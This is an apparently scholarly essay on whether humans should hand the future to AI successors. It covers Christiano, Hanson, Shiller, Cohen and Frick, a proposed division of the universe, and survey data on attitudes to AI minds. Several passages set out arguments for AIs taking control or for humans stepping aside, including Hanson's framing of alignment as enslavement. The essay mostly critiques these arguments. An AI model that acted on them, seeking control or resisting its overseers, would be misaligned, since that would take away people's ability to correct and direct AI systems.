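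Such an AI would be a tool or an assistant, not a successor. Carlsmith doesn't dispute here that if AIs pursued long-term goals with all their power, motives that weren't exactly right would lead to a roughly worthless world, and he thinks current techniques probably won't get them exactly right. So even if he is right that Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about our safety, this is no reason to hand the future to the AIs we know how to build. He would prefer that humans first get help from safe AIs, including help deciding which AIs, if any, deserve to be trusted with the future.

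## Role reversal and fairness as reasons to accept a successor

Some people would hand the future to a successor without first asking what good things that future would contain. They think fairness requires this, because we would want the same treatment if we were in the successor's place.

Christiano worked out the most detailed version of this idea in 2018, when he asked whether an unaligned AI could still be worth having. He calls an AI *aligned* if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes gets this wrong, for example by buying apples because it mistakenly thinks the operator prefers them to oranges. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction.

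If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than that. An AI whose future was half as good as ours would fall well short. A competent aligned AI would easily qualify, but putting it in charge doesn't really mean giving up control, so Christiano was mainly interested in unaligned AIs. He guessed that letting them flourish on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, but thought he might revise that to zero or above 90 percent after more reflection.

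Whether an AI is a good successor is a separate question from whether it is a moral patient. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a commentary on Christiano's argument, calls the first "moral desirability" and the second "moral patienthood". A deposed tyrant, for example, deserves a fair trial, but we don't have to return him to power. Christiano worries that people will confuse the two questions, especially once companies can build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. Hesitating to give such an AI the universe might then seem monstrous.

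### A civilization inside a computer

To show that at least one kind of unaligned AI could be a good successor, Christiano describes a way of making one that he admits is wildly impractical:

- People simulate a planet like Earth and let life evolve there, starting again as often as necessary until it produces a civilization.
- They wait until this civilization is slightly less mature than their own.
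- They show its members the outside world and hand them control of it.

The simulated people would have some advantages over us. They could run at perhaps a thousand times our speed, and an ecological disaster on Earth wouldn't kill them. They would also be in a better position to control any AI they built, because their thinking speed would be closer to its own. But nobody would have designed them to want what we want.

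If every civilization in a very large universe did the same, each would give up its own world, but a simulated civilization much like it would receive one somewhere else. Christiano compares this to musical chairs. The same values would exist in the universe, but in different places, and everyone who took part would have avoided a 10 percent risk of extinction.

Some civilizations would cheat by keeping their own planets while accepting any that others offered. Christiano proposes that the hosts test each simulated civilization and hand over control only if it would have done the same in their position. The civilization must also be selective about whom it trusts, because one that gives its world to anybody might pass the hosts' world on to a cheat. If one civilization in ten passes, the hosts will need about ten attempts. They could save effort by studying how smaller groups make the important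 decisions, without simulating billions of people at once.

The test is informative only if the simulated people think their world is real, so the testers would have to supply convincing fossils and a night sky. Our own fossils and night sky therefore can't rule out that somebody is testing us, in which case our willingness to hand over control might get us out of the simulation. Christiano thinks this argument should appeal even to people who care only about their own civilization, provided the testers can predict behavior accurately.

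That may be too much to expect. One of Christiano's readers thought that predicting how aliens would behave could be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic, since anyone able to rerun evolution could watch the aliens in a wide range of situations and even recruit some of them to explain the others. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* adds that he relies heavily on the word "nice" without defining it precisely, and that a civilization could pretend to be nicer than it is.

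The same commentary raises the suffering of the simulated people. Nine civilizations fail the test for every one that passes, and if their people are conscious, the hosts can't just delete them. Billions of animals may also have suffered while those civilizations evolved. So a test meant to be fair to other minds could involve treating many of them terribly.

### Who could have been in our place

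Christiano says he would find the argument extremely compelling if an AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as we did. We could then imagine choosing a rule behind a *veil of ignorance*, before learning whether we would be the hosts or the simulated people, and we would have as much reason to protect one side as the other.

The simulated people must be the kind of people who would have made us the same offer, but they needn't be our descendants or share our tastes. Christiano doubts that small differences in their history, such as planets 10 percent smaller than real ones, would matter, but he has no clear view of where the boundary lies. A language model is far outside the case he describes, because its developers trained it on human text and rewarded it for being useful, and it was never a civilization deciding what to do about us. It might still be a good successor, but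 the musical chairs argument gives us little reason to think so.

The argument may also be better evidence about what is prudent than about what humans value. Another reader asked whether people who already care about aliens would count the same reason twice if they also accepted Christiano's strategic reasoning. Christiano thought the concern had some merit. If the golden rule appeals to us because it is a good strategy among agents who might have been in each other's place, its appeal is weaker evidence that we value aliens for their own sake. A civilization could take part in the exchange without valuing what the aliens did with its planet.

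Another objection is that the idea of an unaligned good successor is confused. On this view, we would trust the simulated people only because we expected their values to turn out roughly like ours, so a good successor is an AI that is aligned without anyone having intended it.

This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano defines it by what an AI is trying to do, so an AI that never considers our wishes is unaligned even if it builds a wonderful civilization. The reader who made the objection accepted this, but replied that we should judge an AI by what it does, not by whether it is trying to please us.

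That seems right, but it doesn't show that a good successor must want what we want. The same reader pointed out that we can value someone's love without feeling affection for the person they love. If "sharing our values" covers every successor we would approve of on reflection, then good successors share our values by definition, and we still have to find out which minds they are. The objection also leaves out what a civilization gets from the exchange. A host civilization might find its guests' way of life rather dull and still do well overall, because a civilization that shares its values received a world somewhere else.

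### What our ancestors would have wanted

Hanson offers a more familiar comparison. Put simply, his argument is:

- Our ancestors would have disliked many of the values we now hold.
- We are glad that they didn't stop those values from developing.
- Our successors will stand to us roughly as we stand to our ancestors.
- So we shouldn't stop our successors from developing values that we dislike.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that our human descendants were never going to be aligned with us either. Cultures can vary enormously, and they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, so we might live to see human descendants who are more powerful than we are and don't share our values. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen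 them, so we may owe much of our progress to their ignorance.

It is hard to learn much from the fact that we are glad about these changes, because we judge them by values they gave us. Almost any history could produce beings who approve of it in the same way. If slavery had spread everywhere and lasted, today's slaveholders might be grateful that earlier generations had failed to abolish it. A paperclip maximizer would likewise approve of its makers' decision not to interfere with it.

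A better test is whether our ancestors could have come to approve of a change, and only some changes pass it. A cave dweller might pity us for having no cave, but change his mind after a winter in a heated house. A devout farmer in 1300 would be delighted to learn that her distant descendants would live without smallpox, but appalled that many would stop praying, and perhaps no explanation would reconcile her to that.

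Even so, few of us think the farmer would have been entitled to use a potion that fixed her descendants' beliefs forever. We seem to think no generation should have complete control over later ones. This intuition is a good reason to take Hanson seriously, because it doesn't depend on whether our lives are better than the farmer's by any particular standard.

This has limits. If the farmer had foreseen that her descendants would torture people for fun, most of us would want her to do what she could to prevent it. Carlsmith makes a similar reply to Hanson. He says that if human values would drift until our descendants created a world utterly worthless to us, and we care about what the future contains, then we have a reason to control it *more*, even without AI. We needn't conclude that a worthless future is acceptable just because we expected it.

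### Whether AIs are descendants

Hanson's third premise is that our successors will relate to us as we relate to our ancestors. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he says AIs will be "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean anything that shapes how a person and their descendants behave, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. People are now giving AIs a tendency to value things like laughter, love, music and democracy. If these AIs pass that tendency on when they help build new ones, he thinks they will be passing on our genes. He adds that natural selection favors instincts to help one's descendants, even very strange descendants.

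*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson misses a basic distinction in this passage. The two kinds of inheritance differ in ways that matter to people, whatever we call them. Parents pass on DNA to particular children, whereas a few companies are building AIs that most families will have no part in making. One of Hanson's readers asked how people would feel if a single family from another culture were to produce all of Earth's future inhabitants. Many would not regard those inhabitants as their own descendants, even though they would be human.

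His broad definition also makes descent depend on likeness. If AIs are our descendants because they carry on our love of music and friendship, AIs that lost that love would no longer be our descendants in that sense. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* notes that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human and to keep many of our traits even as they become very strange. This is a prediction about AIs, and if it is wrong, his comparison no longer gives a reason to accept them.

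Appealing to natural selection doesn't help either. It favors whatever spreads, and has produced both parents who die for their young and wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. If value depends on valuers, we have no more reason to obey natural selection than to obey cosmic evolution. People usually care about their descendants because they love them, or expect to, and they can ask whether they would feel the same about a particular AI.

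However, descent may not be necessary. If it is wrong to dominate strangers, it could also be wrong to dominate AIs that have nothing in common with us. The next argument doesn't involve ancestry either.

### Keeping one's creations in service

According to Christiano, people such as Sutton and Hanson argue against keeping AIs in permanent service by reversing the roles. If someone had made us, we wouldn't want them to keep us serving their values forever. Hanson describes full alignment as a demand that AIs be "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled".

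This is a convincing argument against enslaving AIs, provided they are moral patients, but it falls well short of justifying a transfer of power. A freed slave is entitled to his liberty and probably to compensation, but not to absolute rule over the country. If we discovered our own makers, we could reasonably demand that they stop ordering us about without also demanding everything they owned. The role-reversal test also applies to AIs, so those that benefited from our fairness shouldn't then take everything we have. Hanson hopes that obsolete humans might at least retire and live off their investments, but he admits that this is far from assured.

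We could also avoid the problem by not making such minds. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel asked whether people would want "gods who are enslaved forever". Christiano said he would prefer to build tools that, like calculators, help people think without being moral patients. If developers can't tell whether they are building a tool or a person, he thinks they should stop until they can. He especially dislikes a compromise in which a company admits that its AIs may be people but keeps making vast numbers of them for profit. Patel compared controlling AIs to stopping an armed militia whose members still have rights. Christiano answered that if we were already worried about an uprising, we shouldn't create a trillion more people who might join it.

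We can owe things to the minds we create without owing it to them to create them. A couple who decide against having a child may miss out on a great deal of happiness, and so may the world, but most people don't think they have wronged the child, because there isn't one. If not having a child wronged that child, even parents with large families would have wronged every other child they could have had. The couple would certainly wrong a child if they had one and sold it into servitude. So although we would surely rather have existed than not, it doesn't follow that refusing to create a mind is even less fair to it than keeping it in service.

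This also weakens Hanson's argument that it makes no sense to be hostile to people who will live in space, or to AIs, before any of them exist. By the same reasoning, we can't yet treat them unfairly either. We are choosing what kinds of mind there will be, and fairness is less useful for making that choice than for deciding how to treat those minds once they exist.

The members of the simulated civilization, by contrast, are alive once the simulation reaches their time, so we would owe them something whether or not they passed the test. Christiano's exchange also benefits civilizations that he supposes already exist elsewhere and could have been the hosts, so it doesn't depend on any duty to minds that nobody has made.

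A mind has to begin with some values, which weakens an objection that a defender of AIs might still raise, that choosing their values in advance resembles the farmer's potion. If the makers refuse to choose, the data and rewards used in training will determine the values, and it is hard to see why makers would show the mind more respect by leaving its values to accident. We would have more reason to complain about our own makers if they had prevented us from ever questioning the values they gave us.

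### Keeping the choice open

Christiano thinks we should try to build an aligned AI first even if we know how to build an unaligned one that is probably a good successor. His reason is *option value*, the benefit of deciding later with better information. With an aligned AI, people could spend a long time finding out what they want and still hand the future to an unaligned AI afterward, but once they had handed it over, they probably couldn't get it back.

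Suppose a successor has an 80 percent chance of creating a future as good as any we could, which we value at 1, and a 20 percent chance of creating a worthless one. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.8. If we first build an aligned AI that helps us find out whether the successor is good, we can accept it if it is and do something equally good ourselves if it isn't, so the expected value is 1. If waiting carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, its value falls to 0.9, which is still better than handing over now. At a 30 percent risk it falls to 0.7, and we should hand over now. Option value is therefore a strong reason to wait only if waiting is fairly safe. Christiano accordingly treats a good successor as a "Plan B" in case alignment turns out to be very hard.

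The unaligned successor might also think for a long time and improve its values. But it would choose by its own standards, and we would have no say if those standards led to a future we hated. Christiano told Patel that most of the goodness of humans comes from this sort of option value. He likes people today more than those of 500 years ago, and those more than the people of 5,000 years before that, so he wants the gradual process to continue. He doubted that even a hundred years would be long enough to make him happy about replacing humans with machines. AI companies might build the technology within a few years, so he wants to separate building it from deciding who should inherit the future.

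Waiting has moral risks too. People could use the time to entrench their present prejudices, or find a new reason to postpone the decision every century. If the aligned AIs that helped them deliberate were moral patients, keeping those AIs in service until people decided would fail the reversal test. Using tools that aren't moral patients, as Christiano prefers, would avoid this, but only if developers can tell which AIs those are.

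The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is more worried about humans keeping control for too long. He wants us to hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, which he thinks would be much better than locking in our current values. He would do this only after the AIs were aligned, coherent and well tested, so he and Christiano agree on what to build first and differ more on how soon humans should give up control. But an AI that revises its values might come to reject the ones that made us trust it, as the farmer's descendants rejected hers.

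## Welcoming other minds and consenting to be replaced

Alexander thought he might still feel a "residual core of resistance" to AI successors even if they were provably conscious, distinct from one another and fond of art and philosophy. He used his story of an alien fleet coming to kill everyone to work out why. In the full version, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, scientists learn of the plan by translating some of the fleet's messages. Science fiction suggests a few tricks, such as microbes or a computer virus, that might work even against aliens this advanced, and Alexander asks whether we should use one if we can.

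Nearly everyone would say that humans may resist aliens who try to replace them. They could say this and still be delighted that the aliens exist, just as a woman can be glad that the family next door is thriving and still call the police if they break into her house.

People might resist being replaced by aliens for two different reasons. Alexander's is that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. He thinks that if they want to do this, they are not as superior to us as they believe. He compares us to Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out, and says it would be very strange to call that preference racist. The other reason is attachment to humanity, which may matter to us in a way that no other species could make up for, however good it was.

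We would fight the fleet for either reason, so we can't tell from the story which one matters more. If the fleet were heading for the cloud people instead of Earth, most of us would hope the cloud people had a virus ready. If the fleet were human, and its crew meant to kill the cloud people and take their planets, many of us would want the crew to fail. Rights explain both reactions, whereas attachment alone would lead us to side with the human crew. To find out whether rights explain everything, we need a case in which nobody violates them.

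### Dwindling by choice

Alexander's optimistic story allows for such a case, since he mentions that humans might die out because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. Suppose people and conscious AIs live together peacefully, and couples have one child on average. Each generation is then half the size of the one before, so a population of eight billion would shrink to about one person after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody kills anyone, takes anyone's property or stops anyone from having children. Meanwhile, the AIs settle the galaxy, write operas and look after the last old people kindly.

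Rights alone give us no reason to resist being replaced by consent. Everyone who exists is living as they chose, and the people who might have been born have no complaint because they don't exist. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AI replacing us if it didn't want to use force.

People can lack a free choice even when nobody uses force. If the AIs had bought so much land that couples couldn't afford a second bedroom, or had designed the sexbots to shrink the population, we could reasonably say they had pushed humans out. Free choices can also add up to something few people wanted. Each couple may prefer to have one child but hope that other couples will have more. Humans could try to solve that problem themselves, for example by paying for nurseries, so they wouldn't have a grievance against the AIs over it.

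Even without these problems, many people would probably find the story sad and want someone to intervene. They couldn't be sad that the universe would be empty, because the AIs would be flourishing. If people trust that the AIs really are flourishing, the best explanation for their reaction is attachment to humanity.

### Keeping what we already have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a conservative bias in favor of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We may value a thing as the particular thing it is, not merely for the value it contains. We may also value it for its special relation to us, as people value their own wedding rings. He adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

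Cohen, quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. He thinks this person mistreats the statue by regarding it as a mere vessel for beauty. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some other philosophers think we should value humanity itself conservatively, as Cohen values the statue. If so, replacing humanity with a slightly better species would repeat the mistake of destroying the statue.

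Cohen's bias has limits. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) explains the bias as a kind of bonus for existing things. If a statue is worth 10 and its bonus is 3, we should replace it only with one worth more than 13. But Cohen asked readers not to expect him to say how much weight his conservatism should have against other considerations, in a passage that Harry (2007) quotes in *The Truth in Conservatism*. This is a serious gap when we apply his view to successors, because many successionists expect AIs to be vastly better than us, and a bonus of 30 percent wouldn't justify keeping humanity over a successor a million times as valuable.

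The bonus also applies to whatever happens to exist. Bader points out that a replacement would get its own bonus once we had made it. Nebel makes a similar point about All Souls, Cohen's college at Oxford. If the college admitted undergraduates, hosted children's parties and became a Christian rock label, Cohen's principle would give us some reason to keep it that way and no reason to change it back. Likewise, if AIs did take over, the principle would then give us some reason to preserve them.

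Cohen's bias could even undermine regret about the takeover, because it covers things that will exist as well as things that exist now. Bader infers that if something will be replaced whatever we do, it and its replacement both deserve the bonus, so the bias gives us no reason to regret the loss. Someone who accepted Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable could conclude that we shouldn't mind it. But we know that our grandparents will die and that other people's babies will be born, and we still mourn our grandparents because of what they are to *us*.

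Samuel Scheffler bases his conservatism on attachments like these. As Nebel explains, valuing something involves becoming attached to it and seeing reasons to preserve it, and we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. We can therefore be attached to humanity now, but not to a successor that doesn't exist yet. In *Why worry about future generations?*, Scheffler (2018) says we have reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity for wanting human generations to continue indefinitely in conditions that let people flourish. He thinks some of our strongest reasons for caring about the human future come from these attachments, though he also leaves a role for beneficence.

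A successor could satisfy some of these reasons. A mathematician who wants someone to settle a famous conjecture may not care whether a human does it. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. Love is harder to transfer. A widower who misses his wife doesn't get what he wants by meeting someone equally lovable, and people who love humanity may feel the same about an equally lovable successor.

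Attachments also vary and change. A successionist who feels no affinity for humans wouldn't have these reasons, and people who grew up with AIs might love them as much as they love other humans. We should expect this if value depends on valuers, but it means attachment might give people much less reason to resist succession in a hundred years than it does now.

### What would have to survive

We also need to know what these people are attached to. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the view that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that we respond properly to this value by keeping humanity going. Frick contrasts this with a duty to create as many happy lives as possible, and thinks we can cherish something without wanting more of it. *'Humanity'* (Finneron-Burns) compares humanity to a forest, which we can respect without planting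 more forests, although we have to replace its trees as they die. So Frick's view gives people a reason to have enough children to keep humanity going, but no reason to make the population as large as possible.

However, Frick thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning, art and a sense of history. Conscious AIs could have all of these. Finneron-Burns describes another of his examples, in which each generation of humans starts from scratch, unaware that the previous one existed. Frick says the species survives in this case but we lose much of what we mean by humanity. If he is right, machines that remembered our history and continued our arguments might preserve more of what he values than these humans would.

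Finneron-Burns resists this conclusion by including human bodies in her definition of humanity, along with reason, culture and flourishing. She says humanity would end if AIs took our place, even if they could do everything we can. To explain why bodies matter, she borrows Williams's idea that something can matter to us without mattering to the universe. We feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that *humans* are the ones making art and discoveries.

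She also says that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. Her definition doesn't require this claim. Humanity ends in both cases, but in one of them a galaxy of minds may go on living happily. Someone could grieve equally for humanity in either case and still be very glad that those minds exist.

Wallace, another philosopher, accepts Scheffler's claim that people love humanity, but argues that they love it as a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings, not just as a biological species. He also notes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend in some way on our biological limits, so changing those limits too much might drain the activities of value, even for successors who inherit our culture. For example, a machine that could move at any speed could learn the rules of the marathon but might not see the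 point of running one.

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Erik Hoel (2022) holds as a basic moral principle that humanity should remain human. He makes this more definite with a "Shakespeare Test", under which a future civilization should still reflect aspects of Shakespeare's work and be able to appreciate it. People who had settled the galaxy and eliminated disease could pass. So could people who never died, since many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. Hoel expects a future to fail if it belongs to genetically designed elites, is full of unconscious machines, or dissolves individuals into a single global mind.

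Hoel's best evidence for the attachment is Pompeii, where plaster casts of the dead show people holding hands and mothers sheltering their children. Jokes scratched on the walls and signs warning visitors about the dog make these people feel familiar after nearly two thousand years. He says their deaths move us so much because of this shared humanness.

Hoel is less convincing when he says that we can't make any moral judgments about inhuman societies. If we can't judge them, we can't call them horrors, as he does. We might also recognize that a creature was in agony without understanding its politics. Humans needn't be the only ones who pass the test. A conscious AI that had grown up with human literature might love *King Lear* more than most teenagers do. Hoel prefers "humans forever" anyway, though he accepts that a human future may include racism, religious wars and even another holocaust.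 One of his readers replied that humanness is the first thing we should get rid of, because our short-sightedness is killing off other species and endangering us too.

### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should arrange our own extinction. Roughly, his argument is:

- We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant traits we choose, including consciousness and the ability to love.
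- We could give them much better lives than ours with the same resources, because evolution shaped us to survive rather than to be happy.
- If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
- So we should let humanity die out and use its resources for artificial minds.

Shiller supports the principle about future generations with the example of global warming. Many people think it would be wrong to leave our descendants a much worse world for our own economic gain, even if different people would have been born had we acted otherwise. He sees no good reason to treat large improvements differently from large harms.

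Under his plan, which involves no murder, suicide or coercion, each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. His proposal is therefore a deliberate version of the dwindling case. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

Voluntary replacement would also require almost everyone's cooperation, because people can consent to having no children only for themselves. If one percent of eight billion people refused, and they and their descendants had three children per couple, there would be eight billion humans again within 12 generations.

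Rights don't settle whether people should cooperate, so the answer depends heavily on whether cooperating would be only a small sacrifice. Shiller argues that the last humans needn't be lonely or in despair. But if Scheffler is right about our attachments, the end of humanity would be a terrible loss to people who love it, even if most of them died long before it happened. The woman with the forest likewise loses something when loggers clear it without her knowledge. Shiller could answer that billions of wonderful artificial lives outweigh our grief, but he would then need a much more demanding principle than the one he starts with, one that requires large sacrifices from us.

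He mostly treats the attachment as a bias. He says that similar attachments lead people to favor their own sex, race or subculture, and that we should set them aside to judge the argument fairly. Attachments can make people unfair, but parents who refused to exchange their daughter for a cleverer, happier child wouldn't be prejudiced. They needn't think she is better than the other child. They would be prejudiced if they falsely claimed the other child was stupid, and unjust if they stole that child's food.

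People can love a culture in the same way. Welsh speakers can work to keep Welsh alive without thinking English is a worse language or stopping anyone from speaking it. If their grandchildren freely gave up Welsh, nobody would have violated the speakers' rights, but the speakers would still have lost something they loved.

Race is a harder comparison for defenders of humanity. Most of us are uneasy when someone wants white people to remain a majority, even if he says he has no ill will and wouldn't use force. We don't feel the same unease about someone who wants people to keep speaking Welsh. One explanation is that anyone can learn Welsh, whereas being white depends on ancestry. If that is right, the comparison supports attachment to human ways of living better than attachment to human DNA. People might then come to regard a conscious robot that grew up speaking Welsh in Cardiff as one of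 their own, much as families adopt children. But welcoming such robots needn't mean agreeing to be replaced by them.

### Dividing the universe

Humans and their successors might both have a future. Shiller would allow a token number of humans to live in small communities for the sake of diversity. Bentham's Bulldog suggests much more generous terms in the essay about handing decisions to morally reflective AIs, which the research organization Forethought published in 2026. Humans would have full control of the solar system and "a big slice of resources". AIs would decide on moral grounds what to do with the rest of the universe, and might fill much of it with happy digital minds.

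Such a deal might be possible because the two sides want different things. Most people care mainly about Earth and its surroundings, and few have plans for distant galaxies because those would take so long to reach. Those who want to create as much value as possible care mostly about distant galaxies, since nearly all the resources are there. Even if humans kept the Milky Way, the AIs would still have nearly all the reachable galaxies.

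Bentham's Bulldog admits that people wouldn't accept just any use of the rest. They would object to giant torture chambers, and they might object if the AIs concluded that the best possible universe contained an enormous number of lives barely worth living. The deal would also let humans go on making serious moral mistakes nearby, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is worth accepting in exchange for good values everywhere else.

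A division that respected human rights would be fairly easy to design, because humans would keep their lives and homes, and they don't own the distant galaxies. The agreement would also have to protect anyone already living in those galaxies and any digital minds that humans might mistreat in the solar system. Making sure that the stronger side kept its promises would be much harder. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota, but it took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there.

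Whether a division would satisfy people attached to humanity depends on what they love. Someone who cherishes humanity in Frick's way could be content with one solar system, because cherishing a thing doesn't require having as much of it as possible. Finneron-Burns would reject Shiller's token communities if they were too small to sustain science and culture. Scheffler hopes human generations will continue indefinitely, which they couldn't do in one solar system because the Sun will eventually die. Hoel wants humans to colonize the galaxy, so he would probably want a larger share.

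Some people may also be attached to humanity's leading role. Under this division, humans would survive but no longer be the main influence on the universe, so the AIs would still be their successors. But loving a people doesn't require wanting it to be powerful. Portugal once ruled Brazil, and plenty of people love Portugal without wanting it to rule Brazil again.

The essay also describes the human share in two ways, as nearby space that humans control and as nearby space governed by something like *current human values*. If humans changed their minds about religion or family life over the next ten thousand years, the second arrangement would hold them to their distant ancestors' opinions. Bentham's Bulldog finds this sort of permanence frightening on a larger scale and compares it to the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. People who love humanity could reasonably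 prefer to let future humans govern themselves, unless they love humans only as they are today.

Self-government wouldn't guarantee that humanity lasted, because people in the solar system could gradually stop having children even if the AIs kept every promise. Someone who objected only to force would have no complaint about this, but anyone who loved humanity would have to persuade other humans to have more children.

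## What people now say about AI minds and human replacement

Arguments about succession often appeal to what most people would feel about a dwindling humanity or a galaxy of happy machines. Surveys can test some of these claims, at least for present human standards. *Concern* for AI minds means thinking it wrong to mistreat them. It differs from *approval* of their flourishing, which means being glad that they exist and do well, and from *consent* to succession. A farmer can think it wrong to torture rats without wanting more rats. Researchers have often measured concern, but they have barely studied approval and have studied consent only indirectly.

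### Concern for AI minds

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies concern for animals and digital minds, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021. Its survey, called AIMS, asks mainly about *sentient* AIs, meaning ones that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the answers of 1,232 adults in the first wave. About 75 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48 percent agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle, the set of beings that a person or society treats as moral patients. Some respondents may not have known the phrase "moral circle". Others may have meant the kind of respect we show flags and graves, without supposing that anything can go well or badly for them.

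Legal rights for sentient AIs are even less popular. In 2023 survey data from Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), 71 percent of respondents said sentient AIs deserve respect, while 38 percent supported giving them legal rights.

In the latest published results, from November and December 2024, 66 percent of a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute ran another survey wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat 2026) gives no results from it.

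People want to respect sentient AIs and also forbid anyone to make them. These views needn't conflict, since someone can oppose breeding dogs with painful deformities without being hostile to dogs. People might support the ban because they expect sentient AIs to suffer, or because sentient AIs frighten them. We can't tell from the question which reason is more common, so support for the ban is poor evidence about whether people would be glad to see such minds do well.

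For *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 1,048 participants to judge how wrong it would be to harm various imaginary AIs. The descriptions varied in 11 features at once, a *conjoint* design that let the researchers estimate how much each feature contributed. Every feature increased participants' moral concern for the AI. The strongest effects came from a human-like body and from capacities for getting along with others, namely expressing emotions, recognizing them, cooperating and making moral judgments.

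A preference for cooperative AIs is easy to defend, because people have good reason to care how a powerful neighbor will treat them. The effect of an AI's body is more worrying for alien successors. The cloud people from our earlier example have no faces or hands, so by this measure they would get less sympathy than a humanoid robot with the same feelings. Either might still get a lot of sympathy, since the experiment only measured differences between AIs and didn't test what it takes for people to care about one at all.

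In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and more than 800 American adults how much various capacities contribute to a being's deserving moral consideration. They explained that such a being matters for its own sake, though not necessarily as much as a human does. Among the public, 44 percent said that emotions contribute "a great deal", 39 percent said so of *valenced* experience, which feels good or bad, 33 percent of subjective experience in general, and 25 percent of intelligence. Almost a third of the researchers said that intelligence contributes nothing, compared with 14 percent of the public.

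These answers give little support to successionists who value intelligence in any form. They fit much better with the idea that a successor must be able to feel something. More people gave great weight to emotions than to subjective experience, which is a little strange because most philosophers would say that emotions matter only if somebody feels them. Perhaps people were just more familiar with the word "emotions".

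In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of AIs that have subjective experience than opposed it, but support was far weaker than for protecting animals or the environment.

In a poll by Public First, most respondents said that an AI should not have human-level rights even if it were as smart as a human or could experience emotions in the same way. People who deny dogs the vote can point to what dogs can't do, but that reason doesn't apply to an AI that matches us in the relevant respect. These respondents may therefore share Williams's view that being human counts in itself. Or they may not have believed the description of the AI. Only 5 percent thought that the most advanced AIs could feel pain, while 70 percent thought that a goldfish could.

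### Approval of their flourishing

We could measure approval by asking people whether it would be good news if astronomers found a distant galaxy full of contented alien minds that would never meet us or compete with us. None of these surveys includes a question like that. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters in early 2026, 74 percent said that life exists or once existed on other planets, but the pollsters didn't ask whether respondents hoped such life was doing well.

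Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) came somewhat closer in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"), the average answer was 4.45, just above the midpoint. If people are this lukewarm about an extra happy human, we shouldn't assume that they would be enthusiastic about an extra happy machine. But people could be indifferent to one more person on a crowded planet and still be very glad that a whole civilization exists.

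Dreksler and colleagues found that researchers and the public were each divided over whether anyone should create AIs with subjective experience. Like the question about a ban, this question does not separate whether people approve of such AIs from whether they fear them.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. The median expert gave a 90 percent chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, and a 65 percent chance that someone will create them by 2100. The experts disagreed about whether the welfare of these minds will be positive or negative overall. These forecasts are relevant to whether a successor would flourish, not to whether people would approve if it did, since someone who expects digital minds to be miserable may still very much want them to be happy. The sample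 may also overrepresent experts who find digital minds especially likely or important.

### How bad extinction seems

Schubert and colleagues borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out why people object to human extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. People who choose the last two think extinction is *uniquely bad*, because they see the final 20 percent of deaths as worse than all the others together.

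Few people found extinction uniquely bad at first, but the share changed when the researchers altered the story. The table gives this share among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. In all, 1,251 British and 855 American people took part.

| What participants read | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The basic story | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% |
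| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| The basic story, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
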